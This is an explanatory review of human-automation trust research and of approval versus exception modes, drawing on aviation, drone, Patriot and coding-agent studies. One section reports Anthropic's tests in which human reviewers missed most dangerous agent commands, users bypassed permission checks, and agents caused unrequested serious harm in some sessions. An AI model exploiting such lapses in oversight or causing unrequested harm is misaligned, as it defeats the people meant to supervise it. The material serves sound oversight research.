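Different errors affect compliance and reliance. Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 people do a flight task while responding to a signalling system that was 90 or 60 per cent reliable. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others. The false alarm rate affected how people responded to alarms but not how they responded to silence, and the miss rate did the reverse. A single trust score for the whole system cannot show which kind of error lowered an operator's trust.

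Behaviour also does not show why an operator accepts advice. Two people may accept the same advice even though only one of them thinks highly of the aid, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that their responses alone would not distinguish them.

### Where operators look

Operators who trust an aid more may look at it less. In Patton's review, trust had an average correlation of −.31 with visual monitoring, but the evidence is thin because this figure comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and the other with six. Weighting the correlations by sample size gives about −.27. Patton excluded a third study, in which 45 people could click to see more information before accepting the aid's suggestion. Those who trusted the aid more clicked more often (r = .35). She argues that clicking takes more effort than glancing and may be a different behaviour.

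*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and also found that people who trusted the automation more looked at it less often. This held only for trust in how well the automation performed, not for trust in how it worked or in the purpose behind it.

The meaning of gaze time also depends on what the operator is looking at. In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust* (2025), drivers with higher trust looked longer and more often at displays inside the vehicle. Longer gaze time may indicate that a driver trusts the car to steer if she is looking at a tablet, but a lack of trust if she is looking at the road.

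Workload can also change gaze without changing trust. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked at the automated task less when they had more to do, although their trust stayed the same. Less looking therefore does not necessarily mean more trust. Gaze is more useful as direct evidence of checking, because if the operator never looked at the fuel figures, she cannot have used them to check the route.

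### How well trust predicts reliance

Researchers often use reliance as a measure of trust, which makes sense only if the two are closely related. To test whether they are, Patton collected studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance from behaviour. Excluding those on monitoring, her table has 25 correlations from ten publications, ranging from −.23 to .71. She gives their weighted mean as .15, but as .13 in her discussion. Weighting each row of the table by its number of participants gives about .165, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

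At a correlation of .15, differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow bell curves, an operator with above-average trust has about a 55 per cent chance of above-average reliance. A manager using a trust questionnaire to find the operators who rely on the aid most would do only slightly better than chance.

The highest and lowest correlations come from very small samples. The correlation of .71 comes from six people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .97. The correlation of −.23 comes from 18 people. The table also mixes several behaviours, including obeying alarms, accepting all-clears and switching an aid on, each of which may relate to trust differently. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than the average correlation.

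Some tasks show a much closer relationship. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, trust and compliance correlated at .59 in one group and .67 in the other. The experiment had only 42 participants, who rated their trust on a single ten-point scale. Those who followed the aid more also steered more safely. Designers hope that trust, reliance and good performance will go together in this way, but whether they do evidently depends on the task and the aid.

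A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), again found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as much as it raised reliance. If an upgrade to the planning aid raises trust by ten points on a 100-point scale, reliance might rise by only five. The exact ratio depends on how researchers convert ratings and behaviour to a common scale, but a manager who judged the upgrade by questionnaire would probably overestimate how much behaviour had changed.

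### Pilots and automation they could switch on

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley studied the relationship between trust and reliance in 17 military aviators for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators managed four tasks at once on a simulator. They could switch on automation for any task, and the simulator prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. They completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation before the experiment and Jian's checklist after each of four five-minute trials.

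Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust automation gave higher checklist scores, but neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on. The type of task made far more difference. Across the trials, aviators switched on automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources, 51 for tracking a target, 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

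The study was too small to rule out an effect of trust. In a simple comparison of 17 people, a true correlation would have to be about .63 to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance. For a true correlation of .15 to have the same chance, the study would need about 350 people. The automation's reliability did not affect its use, although it changed from 70 to 90 per cent between trials. Five minutes may have been too short for aviators to notice the difference, or they may have needed help so badly that they used the automation anyway. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores, at about one point for every ten percentage points of extra use.

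Convenience may also lead people to rely more on a source they trust less. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They rated the experts as more knowledgeable but found AI socially easier to use. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest why raising people's trust may not change their behaviour if something else deters them.

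### Reliance that changes while trust stays level

In Holland, Perry and Neyedli's *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), participants decided whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with a split of 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over six blocks of 50 trials for one group, and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten trials. The researchers analysed data from 80 people, after excluding those whose accuracy before seeing the recommendation was close to chance.

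Trust did not differ measurably between the groups or change measurably within either. But when participants disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer more often as it improved, by about two percentage points per block, and less often as it deteriorated, by about three. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, although the difference between them was. Reliance also changed much less than the aid's reliability, which changed by ten points per block.

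People's reliance may have followed the aid's reliability without any change in their opinion of the aid. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time by herself, and switches in 60 per cent of disagreements when the aid is right but only 40 per cent when it is wrong, because she can sometimes see that it is wrong. If the aid is right half the time, it is right in 30 per cent of their disagreements, and she switches in 46 per cent of them. If the aid is perfect, it is right in every disagreement, and she switches in 60 per cent. Her reliance has risen by 14 points, though she judges each image in the same way. Resolution can therefore make reliance follow reliability with no change in average trust.

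The experiment also improved on earlier work by Rittenberg and colleagues, who inferred reliance from accuracy. In their study, trust fell both when the aid improved and when it deteriorated, while accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. But better advice raises accuracy even if people follow it no more often, so accuracy is a poor substitute for counting how often they switch.

### Differences between people and changes in one person

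Trust and reliance can be closely related within each person even when the correlation between people is low. Suppose three operators rate their trust before and after an upgrade to the aid, and the station records how often they rely on it.

| Operator | Trust before | Trust after | Reliance before | Reliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 60 | 90% | 95% |
| E | 65 | 75 | 80% | 85% |
| F | 80 | 90 | 70% | 75% |

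Each operator trusts the aid more after the upgrade and relies on it more. Yet both before and after the upgrade, the operator who trusts the aid most relies on it least. This could be because people use rating scales differently, or because F is more confident in her own skill. Comparing operators can help show whether a questionnaire identifies the heaviest users, but determining whether an upgrade or a training course will change behaviour requires following the same operators over time.

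Ebinger and colleagues followed 40 drivers and found that, on average, trust and behaviour moved together. In heavy rain, with a car that swerved slightly and part of their pay apparently at stake, drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often than in good conditions. In a later drive, the automation failed and the car swerved into the next lane. Trust dropped at once and recovered gradually. Monitoring also rose at once, but it fell again as soon as the failure ended, before trust had fully recovered.

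Rain could make drivers less trusting and more watchful even if the lower trust doesn't cause the watchfulness. Mediation analysis tries to separate these effects by estimating how much reliability changes trust, and how much trust changes reliance when reliability stays the same. Suppose a ten-point rise in reliability raises trust by eight points and reliance by six. If each point of trust raises reliance by a quarter of a point, trust accounts for two of the six points, or a third of the effect.

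Chancey and colleagues found that false alarms affected compliance partly through trust, and Patton cites two other studies in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on reliance. These results are the best evidence that trust matters to behaviour, and are compatible with a low correlation between trust and reliance across people. However, the experimenters controlled the automation's reliability, not people's trust. An operator who notices more errors may both trust the aid less and overrule it more, so an effect attributed to trust in a mediation analysis could have come from noticing the errors.

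A stronger test would change people's opinion of an aid without changing its output. Patton mentions a 2021 study by Bowden and colleagues in which the experimenters changed only how reliable people believed the automation to be, and both trust and reliance rose and fell with that belief. But people may have relied on the aid more simply because they expected it to be right more often, regardless of how they felt about depending on it.

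## Requiring approval before the automation acts

People who favour approval mode usually give three reasons. The operator can stop a bad drone assignment before it does any harm. She also sees every assignment, which should keep her informed enough to take over if the planning aid fails. Finally, people accept automation more readily when they make the final decision.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, which requires their approval before the automation acts, most often because it gave them control. They shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The survey measured only preferences, however, and pilots who insist on approving every action may still approve the wrong ones.

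### What pilots missed when they gave consent

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (air traffic controllers' instructions about where and how to fly). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots had to notice to refuse or correct what the automation was about to do.

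*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes two main types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is faulty. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot does not expect. The table adds an equivalent for the drone station.

| Conflict | What is wrong | Drone equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks a regulation or another limit on the flight | A route crosses airspace that closed this morning |
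| Impossible goal | The clearance does not fit the aircraft's current state, such as a "descent" to a higher altitude | A route starts from a base the drone has already left |
| Automation does less than expected | It leaves out part of the task | The aid changes the site but keeps the old route |
| Automation does more than expected | It changes something else as well | Changing the site also deletes a no-fly zone |
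| Automation does the task differently | It reaches the goal in an unexpected or undesirable way | The aid saves fuel by flying low over a town |

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

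*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes how, on some aircraft, changing the landing runway makes the flight computer delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, controllers still expect it to meet those restrictions. A pilot who confirms that the new runway is correct has no particular reason to look for missing restrictions. Pilots tend to check the instruments they expect to change, so they often overlook changes elsewhere.

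In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Requiring approval can stop an error before it does harm, but only if the operator can recognise the error from what she sees when she approves.

Whether approval keeps operators informed also depends on how much they do before approving. Olson reports that when software loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly. Pilots have to read the altitude to enter a clearance by hand, but they can approve a loaded one without reading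 it. However, manual entry allows typing errors, which are a common reason for aircraft to depart from their instructions.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a doctoral thesis that appears to cover the same experiment, also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to ask whether a clearance makes sense. The link with low trust in the automation is more surprising, since distrust should make pilots check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who understood the automation poorly both distrusted it and could not predict what it would do. Whatever the reason, a low trust score does not show that an operator is monitoring the automation carefully.

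Conflicts were much more common in these descents than in ordinary flying, so the pilots probably had more reason to be suspicious than they would at work. The experiment cannot show whether they would have caught more conflicts if the automation had acted unless they vetoed it. That question calls for studies that compare management by consent with management by exception, as Ruff and colleagues did with simulated drones.

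### More acceptance and less accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people find automation more acceptable when they make the final decision, and whether they make that decision well. Their 292 participants, mostly students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. For each block of five students, they chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two recommendations for any student never differed by more than two percentiles.

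For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became the final prediction. The other 184 could change it before submitting, as in approval mode. Participants who could make changes chose the model about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who could not. They were also more confident in their final predictions, with ratings of 48 out of 100 rather than 41.

But participants who could change the recommendation made slightly worse predictions than those who had to accept it, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. Passive approval does not explain this, because they changed the recommendation 63 per cent of the time, even though it was already filled in on the screen and they could easily have submitted it unchanged.

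Changing a recommendation improves it only if the change is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the original error. Suppose a recommendation is five percentiles too low and the participant moves it by 11. Raising it makes it six too high, and lowering it makes it 16 too low, so either change makes it worse. If the recommendation is 30 too low, raising it by 11 removes more than a third of the error.

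Participants adjusted the model's recommendations less when its errors were large. They changed 60 per cent of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles, by an average of 9.6 percentiles, and 64 per cent of the more accurate ones, by an average of 11.3. This is probably because they saw the same information as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, the model's prediction would be far off, but nothing in the profile would alert the participant to the error.

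The loss of 0.6 percentiles is small and only just statistically significant, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that review did not help than that it did serious harm. Participants never learned how accurate their predictions were, so they had no chance to improve or to lose confidence. They also chose between a model and another person, so the seven-point rise in acceptance does not show that people who would otherwise refuse automation will accept it if they can approve its decisions.

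Acceptance and confidence rose while accuracy fell. An organisation that surveyed these participants would have concluded that adding a human in the loop was an improvement. The participants would probably have agreed. When asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### Habitual approval

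The participants in Zurich made only 20 predictions each, but operators who approve actions all day may stop reading what they approve, as users of AI coding agents seem to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it runs a command only after the user approves a permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

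A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 999 in 1,000 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. To find out whether reviewers are reading the requests, someone has to include one they should refuse.

Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check used in its "auto mode", which lets the agent act without asking unless the check blocks an action. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per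 cent.

The company also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the other cells.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked and 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Refusing a command whenever either the tester or the check objected would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check stopped alone.

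Testers caught the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more requests. The fall looks like the effect of habit, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who approve requests without reading them may get through more requests, which could explain part of the fall, and fatigue could also contribute. Even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so repetition cannot fully explain the misses.

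Developers also avoid approval requests by giving permission in advance. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request. Most of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. An organisation may therefore officially require approval while many of its developers work under nearly full automation.

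Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which describe what it intends to do before it starts, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often, and a developer can compare one with what she asked for without understanding each command. The 39 per cent shows that users do not approve everything. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the figure does not measure how often users would find a danger hidden in a plan.

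Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default for several groups of customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers who could lose their own files might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also measured detection but not false rejections, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

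The company's comparison of real sessions has different weaknesses. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, and an AI model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional, so developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harm in those sessions even if approval helped prevent it.

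None of this evidence measures trust. A developer may approve the fiftieth request because she trusts the agent, because the requests annoy her, or because she has a deadline. Showing her the agent's past mistakes might help if trust is the reason, but if she is annoyed or busy, she needs fewer requests.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Approval screens usually show the automation's answer first, and the operator then confirms or changes it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, based their experiments on public-sector use of this arrangement. Their main example is RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, and fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not show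 how often officials were wrong to agree, because the disagreement rate also covers prisoners whom the system does not class as high-risk.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case. Its assessments matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other group did these steps in reverse.

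In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged first were right (49 of 74), compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. But most of this advantage disappeared when the first group had to confirm or change the AI's answer. Then 43 per cent of them were right (32 of 74), compared with 34 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

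Across both groups, only 25 participants ended the confirmation step with the AI's wrong answer. Another 58 chose the correct answer, and the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", which was also wrong. Wrong advice can therefore lower accuracy even when the operator rejects it. If a log recorded only whether people overruled the AI, these 67 would be counted as successes.

Judging first also had a disadvantage when the AI was right. Of the people who saw its assessment first, 63 per cent judged both cases correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged without it. This difference did not reappear in a second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer witness statements, but the harm from wrong advice did. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while people who had seen the wrong assessment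 rated it at 28. Again, the two groups were about equally accurate when they confirmed or changed the AI's answer.

Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's answer seems to protect that judgement, but not the final decision if the same person then has to respond to the AI. The system could instead keep the first judgement and send any disagreement to someone else. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and a human auditor or committee considers any differences. They did not test this process, and it could create a lot of work. In their first experiment, it would have referred all 49 correct first judgements in the third case, where the AI was wrong, but 48 of the 74 people who judged first would also have caused at least one referral in a case where the AI was right.

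A drone operator does not have time to plan every route herself before seeing the aid's version, but she could do so for the few most dangerous flights or for a random sample.

### When approval pays

Requiring approval suits actions that can safely wait and are hard to undo. Delaying a drone's takeoff by a minute does little harm, for example, but nobody can call back a missile or a published password. The operator also needs enough time to check each proposed action, since pilots missed more conflicts when they had to hurry.

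The operator also needs evidence that the automation lacks, or the skill to use the same evidence better. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova write that whether review is worthwhile depends partly on the reviewer's expertise and access to the automation's inputs. A drone operator who has only the planning aid's map is in much the same position as the participants who tried to correct the statistical model. Under the break-even rule, the more reliable the aid is, the more selective she must be about overruling it.

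The request should show everything that will change, including effects the operator did not ask for. If changing the runway will also delete four altitude restrictions, the request should list the deletions, because a pilot who sees only "Change runway" has no reason to refuse. For an agent that runs hundreds of commands, approving a plan and then a few irreversible steps may be better than approving every command. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible if such reviews are rare and thorough, but the testers performed poorly early in their sessions, which suggests that keeping reviews rare is not enough.

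Even a poor reviewer can be worth having if the harm is large and no other safeguard would prevent it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each request takes five seconds to answer, and developers catch 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. They would prevent one dangerous command for about every 7,400 requests, or ten hours of work. If they refused 3 per cent of all requests, they would refuse about 220 of those 7,400 commands, nearly all of them safe. The time and the mistaken refusals may be justified if they save a company's main database.

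Human approval takes much more time per dangerous command prevented if an automated check has already reviewed the commands. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six dangerous commands that the check missed, or one for every 175 dangerous commands. At the same rate of danger, people would need to review about 175,000 requests to prevent one more, which would take more than 240 hours. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but a company with a similar check would probably gain more by spending those hours carefully reviewing a few high-stakes actions.

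## Letting the automation act unless the operator intervenes

Approval mode delays even the nine in ten drones whose assignments are correct, whereas exception mode lets them leave on time without any action from the operator. This should make the system faster, reduce her workload, and free her attention for unusual cases, such as a route that crosses a newly reported missile battery. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that with too little automation, operators under time pressure may have more to keep in mind than they can manage.

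The operator saves work only on the assignments she doesn't check, and any errors in those go through. If she checks every assignment before its countdown ends, she works as hard as she would in approval mode.

### When there is no time to ask

Exception mode has its clearest advantage when a fault can do damage within seconds. In *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks*, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) had people run a simulated plant while an automated system diagnosed the plant's faults. The researchers varied how reliable the diagnoses were and recorded accidents and unnecessary shutdowns. Operators could prevent unnecessary shutdowns, but the researchers concluded that the automation must make the final decision when time is critical.

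The system's reliability strongly affected operators' trust in it but not their confidence in themselves. This result does not show whether people trust automation more or less when it can act without them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) had already noted in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that giving automation this authority may be necessary for safety, but that people may not accept it.

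Very short deadlines also make the veto almost useless. Suppose a leak becomes dangerous after 10 seconds and the operator needs 12 seconds to check whether a shutdown is justified. In approval mode, the shutdown comes too late. In exception mode, it comes in time, but the countdown ends before she can finish checking. She can use her veto only if she already knows that the alarm is false, perhaps because a technician is testing the sensor. Otherwise the plant is in effect fully automated, and the organisation should judge the arrangement by the automation's reliability alone.

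### How many decisions one operator can check

Suppose each of four drones needs two decisions a minute, and a proper check takes 12 seconds. The eight decisions require 96 seconds of checking every minute, so an operator who does nothing else can examine at most five of them. If a check finds 80 per cent of errors, her detection rate over all eight decisions is:

5/8 × 0.80 = 0.50

She misses half of the errors, although she is good at recognising the ones she looks for. Training that raised her success per check to 90 per cent would increase the overall rate only to 56 per cent. A clearer display that cut each check to 7.5 seconds, with no loss of quality, would let her examine all eight decisions and find 80 per cent of the errors. (These figures assume that errors are equally common among the decisions she examines and the ones she skips.)

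An operator can run out of time even when her average workload is modest, because decisions seldom arrive evenly. With two drones, she has four decisions a minute, each of which takes 12 seconds to check. If one arrives every 15 seconds, a 15-second countdown gives her time for all of them. But if they arrive in pairs every 30 seconds, she has only three seconds left for the second decision after checking the first. She then finishes checking only half of the decisions, even though she has nothing to check for half of every minute. A 24-second countdown would give her time to check both decisions in each pair.

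Operators with too much to do have to neglect something, and some choose what to neglect better than others. Cummings and Mitchell describe two people who each supervised four simulated drones during a busy mission. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two people are too few to show which strategy is generally better. In exception mode, however, an operator who concentrates on two drones also lets the other two act unchecked.

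### Approval and exception modes compared

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve operators controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft with a decision aid that was right either 95 or 100 per cent of the time. The researchers did not tell the operators how reliable the aid was.

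Performance was measured partly by how often operators detected the aid's errors. It was better in some clear respects under consent than under manual control or exception. How trust related to the supervisory mode depended on the other conditions, so no mode consistently produced more trust. There is little evidence on error detection because one aid made no errors and the other was wrong only once in 20 decisions.

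Accounts of a 2004 follow-up experiment conflict. Cummings and Mitchell report that it found no difference, but *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) reports that exception mode led to higher workload and poorer performance than consent mode.

Reynolds's own experiment found no difference between the two modes. He recruited 24 students, eight each from pilot training, air traffic control training and human factors. Each flew one simulated drone mission in each mode, in random order. The drone took 15 pictures of vehicles, and software that was 80 per cent reliable marked the ones it identified as threats. In approval mode, the participant had to accept or correct the software's answer for each picture. In exception mode, the answer became final after 15 seconds unless the participant responded first or pressed a button to restart the countdown. Participants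 also had to deal with intruding aircraft and a warning light.

| Average result | Approval mode | Exception mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time to process a picture | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Time to deal with an intruding aircraft | 7.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Time to respond to the warning light | 8.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Workload rating | 37.8 | 38.6 |

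None of these differences was statistically significant. The study was small, but because every participant used both modes, its estimate of the difference in accuracy is fairly precise. Reynolds's figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about two percentage points either way. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues later published the same finding in a journal article, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (2013).

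The countdown probably made little difference because it was more than four times as long as participants needed on average. They could judge every picture in either mode, and the high accuracy suggests they usually did. If the software was right 80 per cent of the time, they must have corrected at least 78 per cent of its errors to reach 95.6 per cent accuracy. Exception mode therefore did no harm, but it also didn't reduce workload or speed up the other tasks. The experiment did not measure trust, and it tested operators when they had plenty of time, which is when they need exception mode least.

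Cummings and Mitchell tested a busier task, in which 12 participants each supervised four drones on a bombing mission. For three participants, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' warning. The other nine armed and fired the weapons themselves, using one of three displays. Participants occasionally received a message that a target was no longer on the list. Anyone who missed the message might fire on that target or allow the computer to do so.

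Participants hit eight wrong targets, seven of them in missions with frequent changes of plan. The exception-mode group hit more wrong targets than two of the other three groups did. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that its members relied on the computer without checking its actions against the updated list. But the group with the most basic display also made more of these errors, even though its members fired every weapon themselves. Missed messages could explain the errors in both groups. The differences were not statistically significant, and with three people in each group, one inattentive participant could have produced them.

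### A vehicle that asks for help

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, appears to show that people consider automation more reliable when it acts alone. The 33 participants watched videos of a ground vehicle approaching possible obstacles, with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead. In one mission, the vehicle stopped and asked the participant whether to continue or hand over control. In the other, it decided for itself and the participant could not intervene, so that mission was full automation, not exception mode.

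Participants rated the system's reliability at 5.15 out of 7 in the mission where it acted alone and 4.66 in the mission where it asked for help. Most of this gap seems to come from a difference in the mix of scenarios. Ratings averaged about 6.5 when the drone's picture agreed with what the vehicle saw and about 3 when it did not. Within each kind of scenario, the two missions differed by at most 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The overall averages are consistent with the two views agreeing 60 per cent of the time in the first mission and 50 per cent in the second. Giving both kinds of scenario equal weight reduces the gap from 0.49 to 0.14 points.

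Participants felt more responsible for the outcome when the vehicle consulted them (3.85 out of 7, compared with 2.94), but they did not find that mission more mentally demanding. Consulting them also led to unnecessary interventions. In the scenarios that Andersson and Othman analysed, the vehicle's path was always clear, but participants took control in 32 per cent of cases where the drone's outdated picture showed an obstacle and 8 per cent of cases where it did not. There is no similar figure for the mission in which they could not intervene, so the thesis cannot show which arrangement produced better decisions.

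### Losing track of the situation

An operator who mostly watches may find it hard to take over when the automation fails. Researchers explain this through situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A drone operator may see that a drone has turned north without understanding that it is avoiding a storm or realising that it will now run short of fuel.

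Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those with poorer situation awareness took longer. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they had over the system's decisions. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had gone from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

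This mechanism could also affect approval mode. Someone who accepts a route after a glance thinks little more about it than someone who lets the countdown run out. Approval gives operators a chance to think about each route, but the pilots who approved clearances that software had loaded show that operators may not take it.

Exception mode may even improve awareness when it relieves an overloaded operator. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the exception-mode group answered questions about the current situation best, probably because its members had more time to look at the screens. They were no better than the other groups at predicting what would happen next. Their advantage on the current situation fell just short of statistical significance and again depends on three people, so it is only a hint that freeing an operator's time can sometimes outweigh the effects of passivity.

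The broadest evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the bigger trees are, the harder they fall.

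Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm each failure does. Suppose a higher level of automation saves two minutes on each ordinary flight but adds 20 minutes to the recovery from each failure. It saves time overall if there are more than ten ordinary flights for every failure. If a slow recovery can result in the loss of a drone, even one failure in 1,000 flights may be too many.

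The drop in performance was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Automation chooses the action in both approval and exception modes, so the meta-analysis gives more reason to worry about both than to expect a large difference between them. A designer who mainly fears slow recovery from failures could have the software draw the threat map and let the operator choose the routes.

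Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off when they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they question whether the pattern from simpler experiments applies to complex work. Trained operators may stay informed in ways that a laboratory task doesn't allow, for example by talking to colleagues or following the physical process as well as the software.

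Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study used an unsuitable form of automation, did not measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness poorly. The study may also have had too few participants to detect the effect, and they note that the operators' own ratings partly supported it. The missing measure of routine performance is a serious weakness, because showing a trade-off requires measuring both the gain in routine work and the loss after failures. The reply weakens the claim that the effect disappears in real work, but it gives no new evidence that the effect occurs there. An organisation with experienced staff should test how well they recover from failures and not assume a loss of any particular size.

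### The Patriot losses of 2003

The usual example of a veto window too short to use is the 15 seconds that Patriot crews had in 2003. But in Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), friendly aircraft were lost under both approval and exception modes. The Patriot software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew, working in approval mode, decided to fire. An American F/A-18 was lost in exception mode after a commander told a crew to make its launchers ready while the system was set to automatic, which allowed it to launch.

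In both cases, the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Requiring approval might have saved the F/A-18, but it would not have fixed the misidentification.

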